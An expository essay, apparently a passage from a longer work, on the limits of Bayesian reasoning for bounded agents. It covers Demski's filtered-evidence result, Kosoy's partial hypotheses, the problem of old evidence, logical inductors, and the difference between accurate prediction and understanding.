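This protection is weak for most sentences. Because the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. A reader of *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* pointed out that, for any such margin, the prover can still move the reasoner's probabilities for all but finitely many sentences between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Another comment explains that the reasoner also learns nothing about the prover. The reasoner expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed weights, however one-sided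 the selection has been so far.

An obvious improvement would be a reasoner that could work out how its source picks statements. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, looks for a version of Eisenstat's method in the spirit of an earlier prior that could give positive probability to certain series of sentences generated by a program.

### Four conditions that can't all hold

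There is a limit to how far such improvements can go. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, considers a Bayesian who listens to a speaker making one statement after another, and argues that the listener can't meet all of these conditions:

- **Rich hypotheses.** The listener gives some positive probability to every efficiently computable series of statements that the speaker might make.
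- **Belief in honesty.** P(X | the speaker says X at time t) = 1, whenever the listener thinks it possible that the speaker will say X at time t.
- **Minimal consistency.** P(X) + P(not X) ≤ 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

Demski labels this a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and sketches a proof, in which the speaker slowly lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

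1. The speaker goes through all possible proofs in order and announces what each one proves, repeating "0 = 0" whenever a candidate turns out not to be a proof. This is an efficiently computable series, so the listener gives some positive probability to the hypothesis H that the speaker will follow it for ever.
2. Everything the speaker says fits H, so H gains on its rivals. Suppose it starts at 1%, and the other hypotheses together give each statement a probability of 1/2. After eight statements, H has a probability of 72%.
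3. Take any theorem T, even one that the speaker won't reach for a billion years. H implies that the speaker will say T at some particular time, so the listener must give this at least 72%.
4. Because the listener believes that the speaker is honest, it must also give T itself at least 72%.
5. By minimal consistency, it gives every refutable sentence at most 28%.
6. A program that computed the listener's probabilities would therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that, so the listener's beliefs aren't computable.

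Demski's sketch stops when H passes 50%. Waiting a little longer extends the argument to a listener whose probabilities a program can only approximate.

Some doubt about the speaker doesn't remove the problem. If the listener is only 90% sure of X given that the speaker says it, the listener must still assign theorems a probability of at least 0.9 × 72%, or about 65%, and refutable sentences at most about 35%.

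Eisenstat's reasoner meets every condition except the first. It is certain of whatever it hears, its probabilities are consistent, and a program can compute them to any accuracy. But for any given program, it assigns probability 0 to the speaker following that program forever, so no number of statements could convince it that it was hearing a list of theorems.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

One commenter asked Demski why the listener couldn't be wrong about arithmetic. When H passes 50%, the listener might still think the speaker is 99% likely to announce the negation of T one day and only 1% likely to announce T. Demski replied that H is a hypothesis about one definite series of statements, which includes T. A Bayesian hypothesis already implies all its consequences, even those the listener hasn't had time to work out.

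The commenter then argued that the problem came from assuming that the listener could reason about everything the speaker would ever say, not from honesty. Their reason was that nobody can have a perfect model of something bigger than themselves. Demski disagreed, because each condition on its own allows the listener to have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses.

Demski seems to be right about this. A listener who doesn't trust the speaker can easily believe H, because it can check whether H predicts that the speaker will say T at time t by running the listing program up to step t. It doesn't need to work out whether the speaker will ever say T. A listener who trusts the speaker does need to work this out, because the probability it assigns to T isn't specific to any time.

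Kosoy made the same point with a story about three characters. Alice has repeated conversations with Bob and with Carol. Each of them asks her a question, lets her answer, and then reveals the right answer, and Alice gets a reward if she was right. There are two things she might learn:

- The answers that Bob and Carol reveal are always correct. Alice can use this by memorising them, and then she will be right whenever either of them repeats an old question.
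- Carol's questions and answers come from a certain program, which Alice can run as fast as Carol talks. Alice can use this to answer all of Carol's questions.

Together, the two beliefs imply the answer to any question of Bob's that Carol will ever ask, even if she won't ask it for a million years. To get that answer, Alice would have to run Carol's program until the question came up, and Bob won't wait that long. So Alice can learn each belief but not their conjunction. Kosoy relies on a behaviourist idea of belief, in which believing something means acting in the best way given that it is true. In the usual Bayesian sense, anyone who is certain of two claims is also certain of their conjunction.

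By the end, Demski and Kosoy disagreed more about what to call a belief than about the mathematics. Demski also granted that, for people who already knew the work on logical uncertainty, it would have been better to frame the result as showing that Eisenstat's prior can't be extended to learn richer patterns.

### Honesty as a partial hypothesis

In the first version of Kosoy's story, only Carol gives answers, and Bob only tests Alice. "Carol is always honest" then means that if Carol will *ever* answer Bob's question, her answer is correct. This belief may be too hard for Alice to use or learn, so Kosoy suggests a weaker one that covers only the answers Carol has already given or will give in the next 1,000 steps. The weaker belief can be a partial hypothesis, which leaves Bob's behaviour open. It can't be an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, because that would also have to predict Bob, who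 may be too complicated. If Alice learns the partial hypothesis together with Carol's program, she can answer every question that Carol has already answered or will answer within 1,000 steps.

Demski found this unsatisfying because Alice can't even suspect that Carol is perfectly honest, although to an outsider the limit of 1,000 steps looks like a practical approximation to perfect honesty. He would prefer an agent that could consider the idea and use approximations to reason about it. The same difficulty arises when a reasoner relies on a calculator or a notepad for results that it couldn't produce or store in its own head.

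"The Master is always right" is also a partial hypothesis. If each coin call is written down followed by its toss, as 0s and 1s, the hypothesis means that every second symbol repeats the one before it, and it leaves the calls themselves open. Kosoy (2017) uses this pattern as an example in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, and proves that for any finite or infinite list of partial hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose forecasts almost surely come to agree with every true hypothesis on the list. This holds even if an opponent who can see the forecasts chooses everything that the hypotheses leave open. The forecasts are prices in a betting market, much like a logical inductor's.

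Once a Bayesian has learned a complete hypothesis, its forecasts are reliable arbitrarily far into the future. Kosoy's forecaster converges in a weaker sense, and someone has to decide beforehand roughly how far ahead its forecasts need to be good. Kosoy also leaves aside how much computation the forecaster needs, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a bounded reasoner could run it.

Even Solomonoff's reasoner can have trouble with this pattern. Each of its hypotheses must assign probabilities to the calls as well as the tosses. If the calls behave like coin tosses, a hypothesis can treat them that way and lose nothing. Otherwise, the reasoner might do better than the copying hypothesis on the calls but worse on the tosses, because the bound on its penalty covers only the total. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane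 that the ordinary version of this reasoner can fail to learn the pattern, though a version whose probabilities always sum to 1 does learn it.

Kusum shows that a Bayesian can learn partial rules in general if its hypotheses may consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the device. It may answer at random in borderline cases to avoid contradicting itself. A hypothesis can then use the predictor's own forecasts. One such hypothesis predicts that each toss will match the call, and predicts the calls by repeating the predictor's forecasts. It ties with the predictor on every call, so the usual bound now limits how much the predictor can lose on the tosses. The predictor will therefore learn to trust an infallible Master, whatever the calls are like. But no program can implement a reflective oracle,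 although one can approximate it in the limit, so this Bayesian's beliefs are not computable.

### Groups of honest people

Demski's proof depends on the speaker being able to keep making statements about arithmetic forever. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) shows that trusting honest people can also be computationally too hard with only finitely many people and a single yes-or-no question.

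In the model, a group of people want to know whether some claim is true, such as whether an asset's price will rise. Everyone starts at 50% and gets a private hint. In each round, everyone tells their neighbours in a network which answer they now think more likely, then updates on what they hear. They are all honest and rational, they know the whole network and how reliable each hint is, and all of this is common knowledge.

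The first exchange is easy because people just report their hints and their neighbours add up the evidence. After that, two neighbours may agree only because both listened to the same third person, so a listener has to work out which combinations of hints could have led to everything they have heard.

Hązła and colleagues prove that working out what to say next is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and deciding who can win a game in which two players take turns setting switches, one trying to satisfy a list of conditions and the other trying to prevent it. It is just as hard to tell whether a listener should be almost certain that the claim is true or almost certain that it is false.

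The proof begins with the one-player switch puzzle also used in Cooper's proof about Bayesian networks. Hązła and colleagues build a network in which people's hints stand for the settings of N switches, and choose a number b several times N. What the final listener hears is consistent with every setting. Each setting adds a weight of about 0.6^b to "false". A setting that breaks some condition adds about 0.4^b to "true", but one that satisfies them all adds about 0.9^b. For large b, that is more than all 2^N settings together add to "false". The listener should therefore be nearly certain of "true" if the puzzle has a solution and nearly certain of "false" if it has none. Adding more layers of listeners turns the puzzle into the two-player contest.

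This result is about the worst case. An earlier paper by the same group, *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017), gives a fast method for transitive networks, where people also hear directly from everyone their neighbours listen to. Conversations between two people are easier too. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians must have the same opinion if they share a prior and their opinions are common knowledge. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such people can probably get within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Aaronson's method for simulating the conversation also takes no longer when they know more, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1.

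More recent work drops the requirement that people be Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives methods for reaching agreement that are fast even in the worst case. They require people to be calibrated in certain ways, but not to work out everything that the other person's statements imply. Two people can still agree without having pooled what they know, and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) addresses that problem.

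All these examples are rather artificial. Demski looked for a convincing everyday case of somebody with a strong outside view and no inside view, but didn't find one. A reply from 2023, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, proposes the news as a practical case where Bayesian updating fails. In its example, news sources fall into two camps, each with some reliable members, and anyone who comes to believe one camp will find most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. The reply argues that a reader can't feasibly work out when to switch sides, because inference in Bayesian networks is hard. One commenter asked for a precise description of the network and a proof. The argument needs both, since inference is easy in many networks. Another commenter pointed out that readers can often check a report, for instance by reading the text of a proposed law. The sources in this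 example also lack the kind of record that made the Great Master worth trusting.

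## New hypotheses and evidence that is already known

A bounded reasoner often thinks of a hypothesis only after seeing evidence that bears on it. The standard example is the shift in Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. The perihelion moves a little with every revolution, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, but under Bayes's rule the shift seems to add no support, because it was already known.

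The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980. Let H be general relativity and E the shift of Mercury's perihelion. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) was 1. Anything certain stays certain on the supposition that H is true, so P(E | H) was 1 as well, and

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

If E is already certain, conditioning on it does not change the probability of H. Even if P(E) is only 99.9%, conditioning on E can multiply the probability of H by at most 1/0.999, or about 1.001. Eells lists Glymour's other examples in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, including the support that Kepler's laws of planetary motion gave to Newton's theory of gravitation.

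Philosophers call a fact like E *old evidence*. An ideal Bayesian has considered every hypothesis before learning E. A bounded reasoner can learn E first and only later think of the hypothesis, or can already have the hypothesis and only later see its link to E. Einstein developed general relativity after the facts about Mercury's orbit were known, and he then needed some time to find out what the theory implied about Mercury, as Sprenger (2015) points out in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*.

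Even evidence that arrived after the hypothesis eventually becomes old, and we still want to say that it supports the hypothesis. Eells proposes that E is evidence for H if learning E raised the probability of H at some point in the past. This makes the answer depend on the order in which a person learned things. Suppose H starts at 50%, and would go to 70% given E alone, 90% given another fact F alone, and 80% given both. Someone who learns E first sees it raise H from 50% to 70%. Someone who learns F first sees E lower H from 90% to 80%. Once both people have learned both facts, they agree about everything, but E is evidence for H for one of them and against H for the other. To avoid this, the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested to Eells comparing the current probability of H with its probability given all the evidence except E. Here H is at 80% with E and would be at 90% without it, so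 E counts against H for both people.

### Learning that a hypothesis implies the evidence

What Einstein learned in November 1915 was that general relativity implies the shift, not that the shift occurs. Garber proposed in 1983 to treat the implication as the new evidence. The obstacle is that a coherent reasoner is already certain of every implication. Garber's way round it is to add "H implies E" to the reasoner's language as a separate sentence with no internal structure. The laws of probability don't fix the value of such a sentence, so the reasoner can give it 40% and still be coherent. To make it behave somewhat like an implication, Garber requires that

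P(H and E and "H implies E") = P(H and "H implies E")

Anyone who is certain of H, and certain that H implies E, must then be certain of E. Garber proved that a reasoner can meet this requirement, be certain of E, and still become more confident of H on learning that H implies E. One of his examples has these probabilities:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
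| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of H starts at 0.4. When the reasoner learns that H implies E, it crosses out the right-hand column, and the probability of H rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The reasoner who worked out three digits of pi an hour after the box had printed three 1s did much the same thing. The extra sentence is essential because, without it, learning that H implies E would only rule out cases where H is true and E is false, and a reasoner who is certain of E already gives those cases a probability of 0.

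Garber's theorem shows that such probabilities exist, but not that anyone should have them. If we change the table to 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, H still starts at 0.4 and all of Garber's conditions still hold, but learning that H implies E now lowers the probability of H to 0.25. Eells accepts the general strategy but objects that Garber says little about why the discovery should raise the probability. The added requirement is also so weak that "implies" could just as well mean "and". Van Fraassen (1988) argued against Garber's reply, though he considered it the main contender for a solution.

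Richard Jeffrey tried to supply the missing argument, also in 1983. His main assumption is that a reasoner shouldn't become less confident of H on learning only that H settles whether E is true, without learning which way. Newton, for example, became more confident of his theory of gravitation because it would have something to say about the tides, before he knew what. Sprenger objects that a theory that makes many definite predictions is worth pursuing but no more likely to be true. The assumption also has a strange consequence. Since E is certain, H can't be true if it implies that E is false. So if H seemed equally likely beforehand to imply that E is true or that E is false, learning that it implies E must at least double the probability of H, which is impossible if that probability starts above 50%.

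In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed different assumptions, which concern whether H adequately explains E and whether H's best rival does. The percentages in this table are invented, but they fit those assumptions.

| Probability of H if | The rival explains E | The rival does not explain E |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 50% | 80% |
| H does not explain E | 10% | 30% |

Both figures in the top row are at least as high as either figure in the bottom row. A reasoner who learns that H explains E moves to some average of the top row, and one who learns the opposite moves to some average of the bottom row. The discovery therefore raises the probability of H, however likely the rival is to explain E. This argument works even if the explanation isn't a deduction. Its weakness is that its assumptions are close to its conclusion, so anyone who doubts that explaining a known fact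 makes a hypothesis more probable will doubt them too. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, give rivals a larger role. They hold that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we know.

### Imagining not knowing the evidence

In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, but that an ordinary Bayesian solution exists. Sprenger describes the view Howson developed in the 1980s, that E supports H if learning E would make someone who didn't already know it more confident of H. This fits much of scientific practice. Statisticians routinely ask how probable their data would be under each hypothesis, and they don't set that probability to 100% just because they have seen the data.

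But it is hard to say what a particular person would believe without E. Removing E from someone's beliefs also means removing whatever implies it, and there may be many ways to do that. Without Mercury's anomaly, perhaps nobody would have thought of general relativity. Eells adds that knowing E may once have saved the person's life, so without that knowledge they would now be dead and have no beliefs.

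Sprenger combines Howson's idea with Garber's. He replaces the real person by an imagined scientist who understands the theories well but reasons imperfectly and doesn't know all the past observations. Let p be this scientist's probabilities and R the claim that H implies E. Sprenger makes three assumptions:

- If H and R are both true, E is certain: p(E | H and R) = 1.
- If H is false, then R makes no difference to E, which still has some chance of being true.
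- If H is true but R is false, E is not too probable. The exact limit is the odds of R given H divided by the odds of R given that H is false.

Sprenger defends the second assumption with the example of a friend who has had to cancel a ski trip and mentions that the trip would have made him buy a winter jacket. His remark is no evidence about whether he will buy one now. The limit in the third assumption is 1 if R by itself is no evidence about H, and in that case the assumption is only that E isn't certain.

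Sprenger proves from these assumptions that p(H | E and R) > p(H | E). Suppose H and R are independent, with probabilities of 20% and 50%. E has a 30% chance if H is true but doesn't imply E, and a 10% chance if H is false. Learning E raises the probability of H to 62%, and learning R as well raises it to 71%. Learning R without E would leave it at 20%.

By the theorem, R adds no support if a theorist adjusted H until it implied E, because R is then unsurprising to anyone who knows E. The more surprising the implication, the more support it adds. But Einstein already knew how Mercury moves when his confidence rose. Sprenger's result describes that change only if Einstein's earlier confidence matched that of the imagined scientist who had just learned E, and a real person's confidence needn't match it. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old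 evidence*, argues that both Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's fail, or lack good motivation, when a hypothesis makes the evidence probable without implying it.

Elga and Rayo model Watson as having different probabilities for different situations, which suggests another way to represent a person who knows E and can also reason as if they didn't. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* defends a solution of this sort and argues that the other solutions already assume something like a divided mind.

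### Hypotheses that arrive late

All these replies give H a probability before the discovery. If nobody had thought of H, there is no table to cross a column out of. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested keeping a place for such hypotheses in the form of a *catch-all*, the claim that none of the hypotheses proposed so far is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which comes in several versions:

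- The "vocal" reasoner carries the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood through every calculation as symbols, so its posteriors never become definite numbers.
- The "silent" reasoner ignores the catch-all. It gives a new hypothesis any probability it likes and scales down the others, keeping their ratios.
- The "hybrid" reasoner takes the newcomer's prior out of a reserve that belongs to the catch-all, and then works out its posterior from all the evidence so far.

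We can try the hybrid version on the push-button box. The reasoner gives "fair coin" 0.6 and "always 1" 0.15, and keeps 0.25 in reserve. The box prints 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which rules out "always 1". Then somebody suggests that the box alternates, and the reasoner gives this a prior of 0.05 from the reserve. The likelihood is 1 under "alternates" and 1/64 under "fair coin", so "alternates" gets a probability of 84%. The old evidence supports the new hypothesis, as Glymour thought it should.

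If a standard Bayesian has the true hypothesis on its list, its forecasts will almost surely converge to the true probabilities. De Heide (2021), working with Sterkenburg, asked in *Bayesian learning* whether open-minded reasoners have the same guarantee once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They do if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but if false ones keep arriving forever, none of the proposed versions of the open-minded reasoner guarantees convergence.

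This is easy to see for the silent version, since nothing stops it from giving 50% to every new hypothesis. The hybrid version fails because of *overfitting*, in which a hypothesis matches the accidents of past data. Suppose a coin is fair and "fair coin" is on the list. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that this exact series of results was bound to happen, and that the next toss has a 90% chance of being heads. The new hypothesis has a prior of only one in a thousand, but its likelihood is 1, while the likelihood of "fair coin" is about one in a million. It therefore starts out about a thousand times as probable as "fair coin", and the reasoner's forecast moves close to 90%. Later tosses will provide evidence against it, but by then somebody can have proposed another. The reserve forces later hypotheses to have ever smaller priors. But every toss halves the likelihood of "fair coin", so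 after enough tosses a new hypothesis can make up for its smaller prior, and the reasoner's forecasts keep going wrong forever.

This does not contradict the standard guarantee, even though the true hypothesis keeps a fixed positive share of the prior throughout. A Bayesian that had the whole list from the start would almost surely converge, but "almost surely" allows exceptions with a total probability of 0, and which series are exceptions depends on the list. In this example, somebody writes the list to match the series that actually occurs, which makes that series an exception.

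De Heide and Sterkenburg repair the hybrid version by stipulating that a new hypothesis gave all past data the same probability as the reasoner did at the time. Old evidence then counts neither for nor against the new hypothesis, so its posterior when it is added equals its prior. Combined with the limited reserve, this restores the guarantee for forecasts of the next symbol. Whether the guarantee extends to all future events is an open question. The stipulation comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, where forecasters use it to handle experts who sometimes abstain.

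With the repair, "alternates" enters at 6% instead of 84%. Each further symbol that fits doubles its odds against the coin, so it needs four more to pass 50%. That is a small delay in exchange for protection against overfitting. But the reasoner also gives general relativity no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, so the repair keeps the guarantee at the expense of the judgement that started the discussion. De Heide and Sterkenburg also leave open when a reasoner should accept new hypotheses at all. Scientists usually look for them only when the existing ones fit badly, and a rule requiring this might block some of the endless supply of new hypotheses.

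### The friend who saw it coming

Sometimes it is clearly right to give no credit for old evidence. Demski's example is a friend who says "I saw that coming" whenever the stock market rises or falls. If someone asks how, the friend tells a fairly plausible story about recent news. Each story fits what happened, but the friend would have told a different one if the market had gone the other way.

Suppose the friend does this for ten days. There are 1,024 possible patterns of rises and falls, and a story for each. An ideal Bayesian considers every story beforehand. Say it gives the stories a total prior of 10%, divided equally, and gives the other 90% to the hypothesis that the market moves like a fair coin. After ten days, only one story fits the data. Its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the coin hypothesis, but its prior was only 1/1,024 of the 10%, so its posterior probability is exactly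 10%. A bounded reasoner hears only the story that fits. If it gives that story a prior of 10% and then updates on the same ten days, the story's posterior probability is over 99%.

The order of discovery matters to a bounded reasoner because its evidence can guide its search for hypotheses. Evidence found after a hypothesis was proposed could have gone against it, but if the evidence came first, a good fit may show only that someone looked for a hypothesis that fits. As with the speaker who reports only heads, the reasoner would need to account for how the selection works, but people rarely know how many failed ideas a theorist discarded before the published one.

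Some philosophers conclude that fitting known data never supports a theory. *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* traces an argument for this to Charles Peirce and Carl Hempel. Infinitely many incompatible hypotheses fit any finite set of data, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the one somebody designed. Howson replied that designing a hypothesis to fit the data doesn't cancel their support. Statisticians often choose the version of a model that makes their data most probable, and nobody thinks the data are then irrelevant to it. John Earman, another philosopher of science, worried more specifically about counting evidence twice. A person who already knows about Mercury's orbit may give general relativity a generous prior because it fits, and then raise the theory's probability again for the same fit.

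*Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* also describes conditions under which it would not matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. Its agents choose priors that add as little information as possible to what they know, and they recalculate everything when they encounter a new theory. If they know enough about what each of their theories predicts, they rank those theories as an ideal agent would, but bounded reasoners often lack this knowledge.

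### Full credit, no credit and bets on a method

Demski compares two ways a bounded reasoner might imitate an ideal one. An admirer of Solomonoff induction can say that people approximate it by searching for hypotheses. When they find a new one, they should multiply its prior by the probability it assigns to all the data so far. It doesn't matter that they already knew the data, because the ideal reasoner would have had the hypothesis from the beginning.

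Overfitting does little harm here as long as a hypothesis's prior reflects its length. A program that lists the results of 20 coin tosses needs about 20 more bits than one that treats them as random. This divides its prior by about a million, which cancels its gain in likelihood. De Heide and Sterkenburg's new hypotheses could mislead the reasoner because their priors were not tied to their length.

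A logical inductor gives a new hypothesis no credit for predicting facts that are already known, because shares in those facts already cost $1, which is all they pay out. In 1915, a trader with a new theory of gravity could profit from predicting how much the sun bends starlight, which had not yet been measured, but not from explaining the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

The market also has a defence against someone who, like the prover in the last section, chooses which consequences to point out. Noticing that H makes a known fact improbable doesn't necessarily lower the price of H, unless H contradicts the fact.

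Demski thinks it is wrong to rule out credit for old evidence altogether, and reports Sam Eisenstat's idea for how a logical inductor can get around the difficulty. A trader can bet on a *method* of finding hypotheses, even though it can't bet on the old evidence.

1. The trader specifies a method precisely enough for anyone to check later what it produces.
2. It bets that the method will eventually turn up a hypothesis that fits the old evidence. This is still an open question, so the price is below $1.
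3. If the method succeeds, the trader collects its winnings.
4. It uses the money to bet on what the new hypothesis predicts next.

For example, a trader in 1910 might have bet that physicists who insisted on certain principles about space and time would find a theory that gives Mercury's orbit correctly. It would have won that bet in November 1915. General relativity itself would have earned nothing for matching Mercury's orbit, which was already known, but the trader could have bet its winnings on the theory's prediction about the bending of starlight.

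The method can even be one that no trader could carry out. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, but its probabilities are well defined, so a trader can bet on which outcomes will turn out to have high probability under it. If such bets keep winning, the market moves towards forecasts that Solomonoff's reasoner would later endorse. A trader can also bet that every theorem the market sees will turn out to have a proof. This is one way a logical inductor can learn to take proofs seriously before any prediction based on them has succeeded.

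Eisenstat's idea doesn't help the friend, because "whatever story I think of afterwards" doesn't specify a method that anyone could check. The idea does reward a school of thought that said in advance how it would look for explanations. Demski calls the account informal, and it has an obvious gap. Someone who first hears of both a theory and the method behind it after the evidence is in could not have bet on either beforehand. Support for the theory then has to come from traders who have already made money from similar methods.

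### Between prediction and retrodiction

Richard Ngo, who has argued against Bayesianism as a general account of knowledge, thinks that scientists give some weight to a *retrodiction*, which is a correct account of something already known. They give much more weight to a successful prediction. Ngo agrees that Solomonoff's reasoner doesn't need this distinction, because its prior already penalises any extra digits that a hypothesis uses to encode information about the data.

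Scientists can't count exactly how many binary digits a theory takes to state, because a theory exists partly in people's heads, and even one written as equations needs further assumptions before it predicts anything. A theorist can hide a lot of complexity in those assumptions. An error of ten binary digits in judging a theory's length changes its prior by a factor of about a thousand, as much as correctly predicting ten coin flips would. This is a good reason to discount retrodictions, and it suggests discounting them more for a vague theory with many adjustable parts than for one like general relativity.

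Ngo would like a market that does the discounting itself. Dealers in financial markets charge slightly more when selling than they pay when buying, because the other party may know something they don't. Traders could be just as wary of a competitor that appeared after the evidence. It is unclear how they would know when it appeared, or how to credit it without rerunning the whole market as if it had been there from the start. Ngo also suggests letting traders give money to one another. A theory with one mistake could then pass most of its credit to a corrected version, as happens in science, so that the new version wouldn't start from nothing.

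One reader of Ngo's proposal would keep Solomonoff induction as the ideal but assume that reasoners can measure complexity only very unreliably. On this view, retrodiction is a problem only because people misjudge how much complexity they have put into a hypothesis. We could compare methods such as logical induction by how close they come to the ideal despite this unreliable measurement. This keeps the account simple and explains why a reasoner who measures complexity more accurately should rely less on predictions made in advance.

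Another reader objected that simplicity has no value of its own. In statistics, given enough data, a common penalty for complicated models gives the same ranking as testing each model on observations left out when fitting it. On this view, people should test predictive ability directly, which they can do with old data by hiding some of it from whoever builds the model. This works well for a computer program, which has only the data its user supplies. It is harder with people, who may have known the relevant facts for years before they start work on a theory.

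## What an inside view adds to accurate prediction

A market that copies the Great Master will forecast coin tosses as well as anyone could, so anything it still lacks must show up somewhere other than in those forecasts.

The physicist David Deutsch would say that it lacks understanding. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines memorising a formula that gives every planetary position on record. The formula is easier to remember than the astronomical archives, and it covers dates that no archive includes. But Deutsch thinks it gives no more understanding of the planets' motions than the archives do. General relativity does give that understanding, because it explains gravity by the curvature of space and time, and the planets' positions are only one consequence of that.

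Deutsch argues against instrumentalists, who hold that a theory is only a tool for predicting observations. He imagines an alien scientist giving us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the ship will explode on take-off. They would still have to design the ship themselves and work out why it explodes. The oracle would save them the cost of test flights, so it would replace experiments but not theories.

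The engineers have too many possible designs to ask about them all, which is a problem for the answer an instrumentalist could give, that they should ask about more designs. A ship with only 100 yes-or-no design choices has about 10^30 versions, and asking about them all at a billion questions a second would take 40 trillion years. The engineers could instead change one part at a time and see whether the explosion goes away, but that is already how engineers look for explanations.

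Deutsch (2016) later added that no prediction can be entirely without explanation. A testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it and which circumstances would spoil the test. For example, even the Master's followers need to know which toss each call predicts.

### Models whose parts constrain one another

Demski (2018), in *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, agrees with Deutsch that prediction and understanding are different, but regrets that Deutsch gives no technical account of either explanation or understanding. Demski's own attempt starts from three tests of a model, which a LessWrong writer called Valentine proposed in *Gears in understanding* (2017):

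1. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer from that?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is right but one of its variables has a different value?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the rest?

Valentine's main example is a closed box of gears. Someone turns the left-hand gear anticlockwise, and the question is which way the right-hand gear will turn. Joe looks inside and says "clockwise". His answer is evidence, and the evidence gets stronger with each additional person who looks and agrees.

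Then we open the box ourselves and find, say, five gears in a row. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the fifth must turn the same way as the first, anticlockwise. Either our model is wrong or everyone who sides with Joe is, however many of them there are. If the last gear does turn clockwise, the model can be wrong in only a few ways, such as one of the gears sliding along a track instead of turning. By contrast, when one of the Master's predictions fails, a follower learns only that the Master can fail.

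The tests also distinguish between two pupils who both add 25 and 18 correctly. One carries the 1 because the teacher said to, and would be stuck if they forgot the rule. The other knows that 5 and 8 make one ten and three ones, so they could work out the rule again.

A model can pass these tests and still be false. Valentine is clear that they test how the model's parts fit together, and that someone still has to check the model against the world.

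### Predictions that anyone can work out

Demski's essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which calls a theory technical if it concentrates its probability on precise outcomes. Suppose one theory gives 90% to the number 51, and another spreads 90% evenly across the fifties, giving 9% to each number. Seeing a 51 then favours the precise theory by ten to one. This penalises vagueness well, but understanding can't consist of making precise predictions, because the Master's forecasts are perfectly precise and the followers don't understand them at all.

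Demski first proposes that a hypothesis should be *well-defined*, meaning that anyone can work out what it predicts without extra information. If a coin is fair, the probability of exactly three heads in five tosses is 10/32, because ten of the 32 equally likely sequences contain exactly three heads. The tosses are random, but everyone who does the calculation correctly gets 10/32. But only the Master can work out what "the Master is always right" predicts for tomorrow.

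An ideal Bayesian can attach definite probabilities to that hypothesis, but those probabilities depend on the rest of its beliefs. In the earthquake example, the chance of an earthquake rose to 8.3% only because the reasoner had thought the Master 90% likely to forecast one. A reasoner who put that figure at 50% would have stayed at 1%. Neither could work out the other's number without knowing the other's opinions.

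This matters for *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that one's theory had predicted it. Scientists guard against it by announcing their predictions in advance. Yudkowsky calls this rule a custom, not a theorem, because in probability theory a hypothesis's predictions are the same no matter when someone calculates them. People need the custom because they adjust the predictions to fit the result. Yudkowsky cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters took both fear and calm in a prisoner as proof of guilt.

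Demski thinks the need for the custom depends on the hypothesis, not on whether the reasoner is an ideal Bayesian. If someone who has never heard of Bayes claims afterwards that the fair-coin model made four heads likelier than three, anyone can redo the calculation and show that the claim is wrong. But if an ideal Bayesian reports what "the Master is always right" implied about an earthquake, outsiders can't check the figure unless they have a record of it from before the event.

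Psychologists have been debating a practical version of this, *preregistration*, which means publishing one's predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, blame psychology's unreliable results on theories flexible enough to explain anything. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, add that existing observations can rigorously test an after-the-fact explanation if it implies more than it was introduced to explain. A conference talk, *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), grants that a theory with clear predictions may not need preregistration in principle. But it argues that few people have the skill and time to establish that a theory is clear, while everyone recognises the value of a correct prediction. I find this persuasive because there are few theories whose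 predictions every bounded reasoner can work out.

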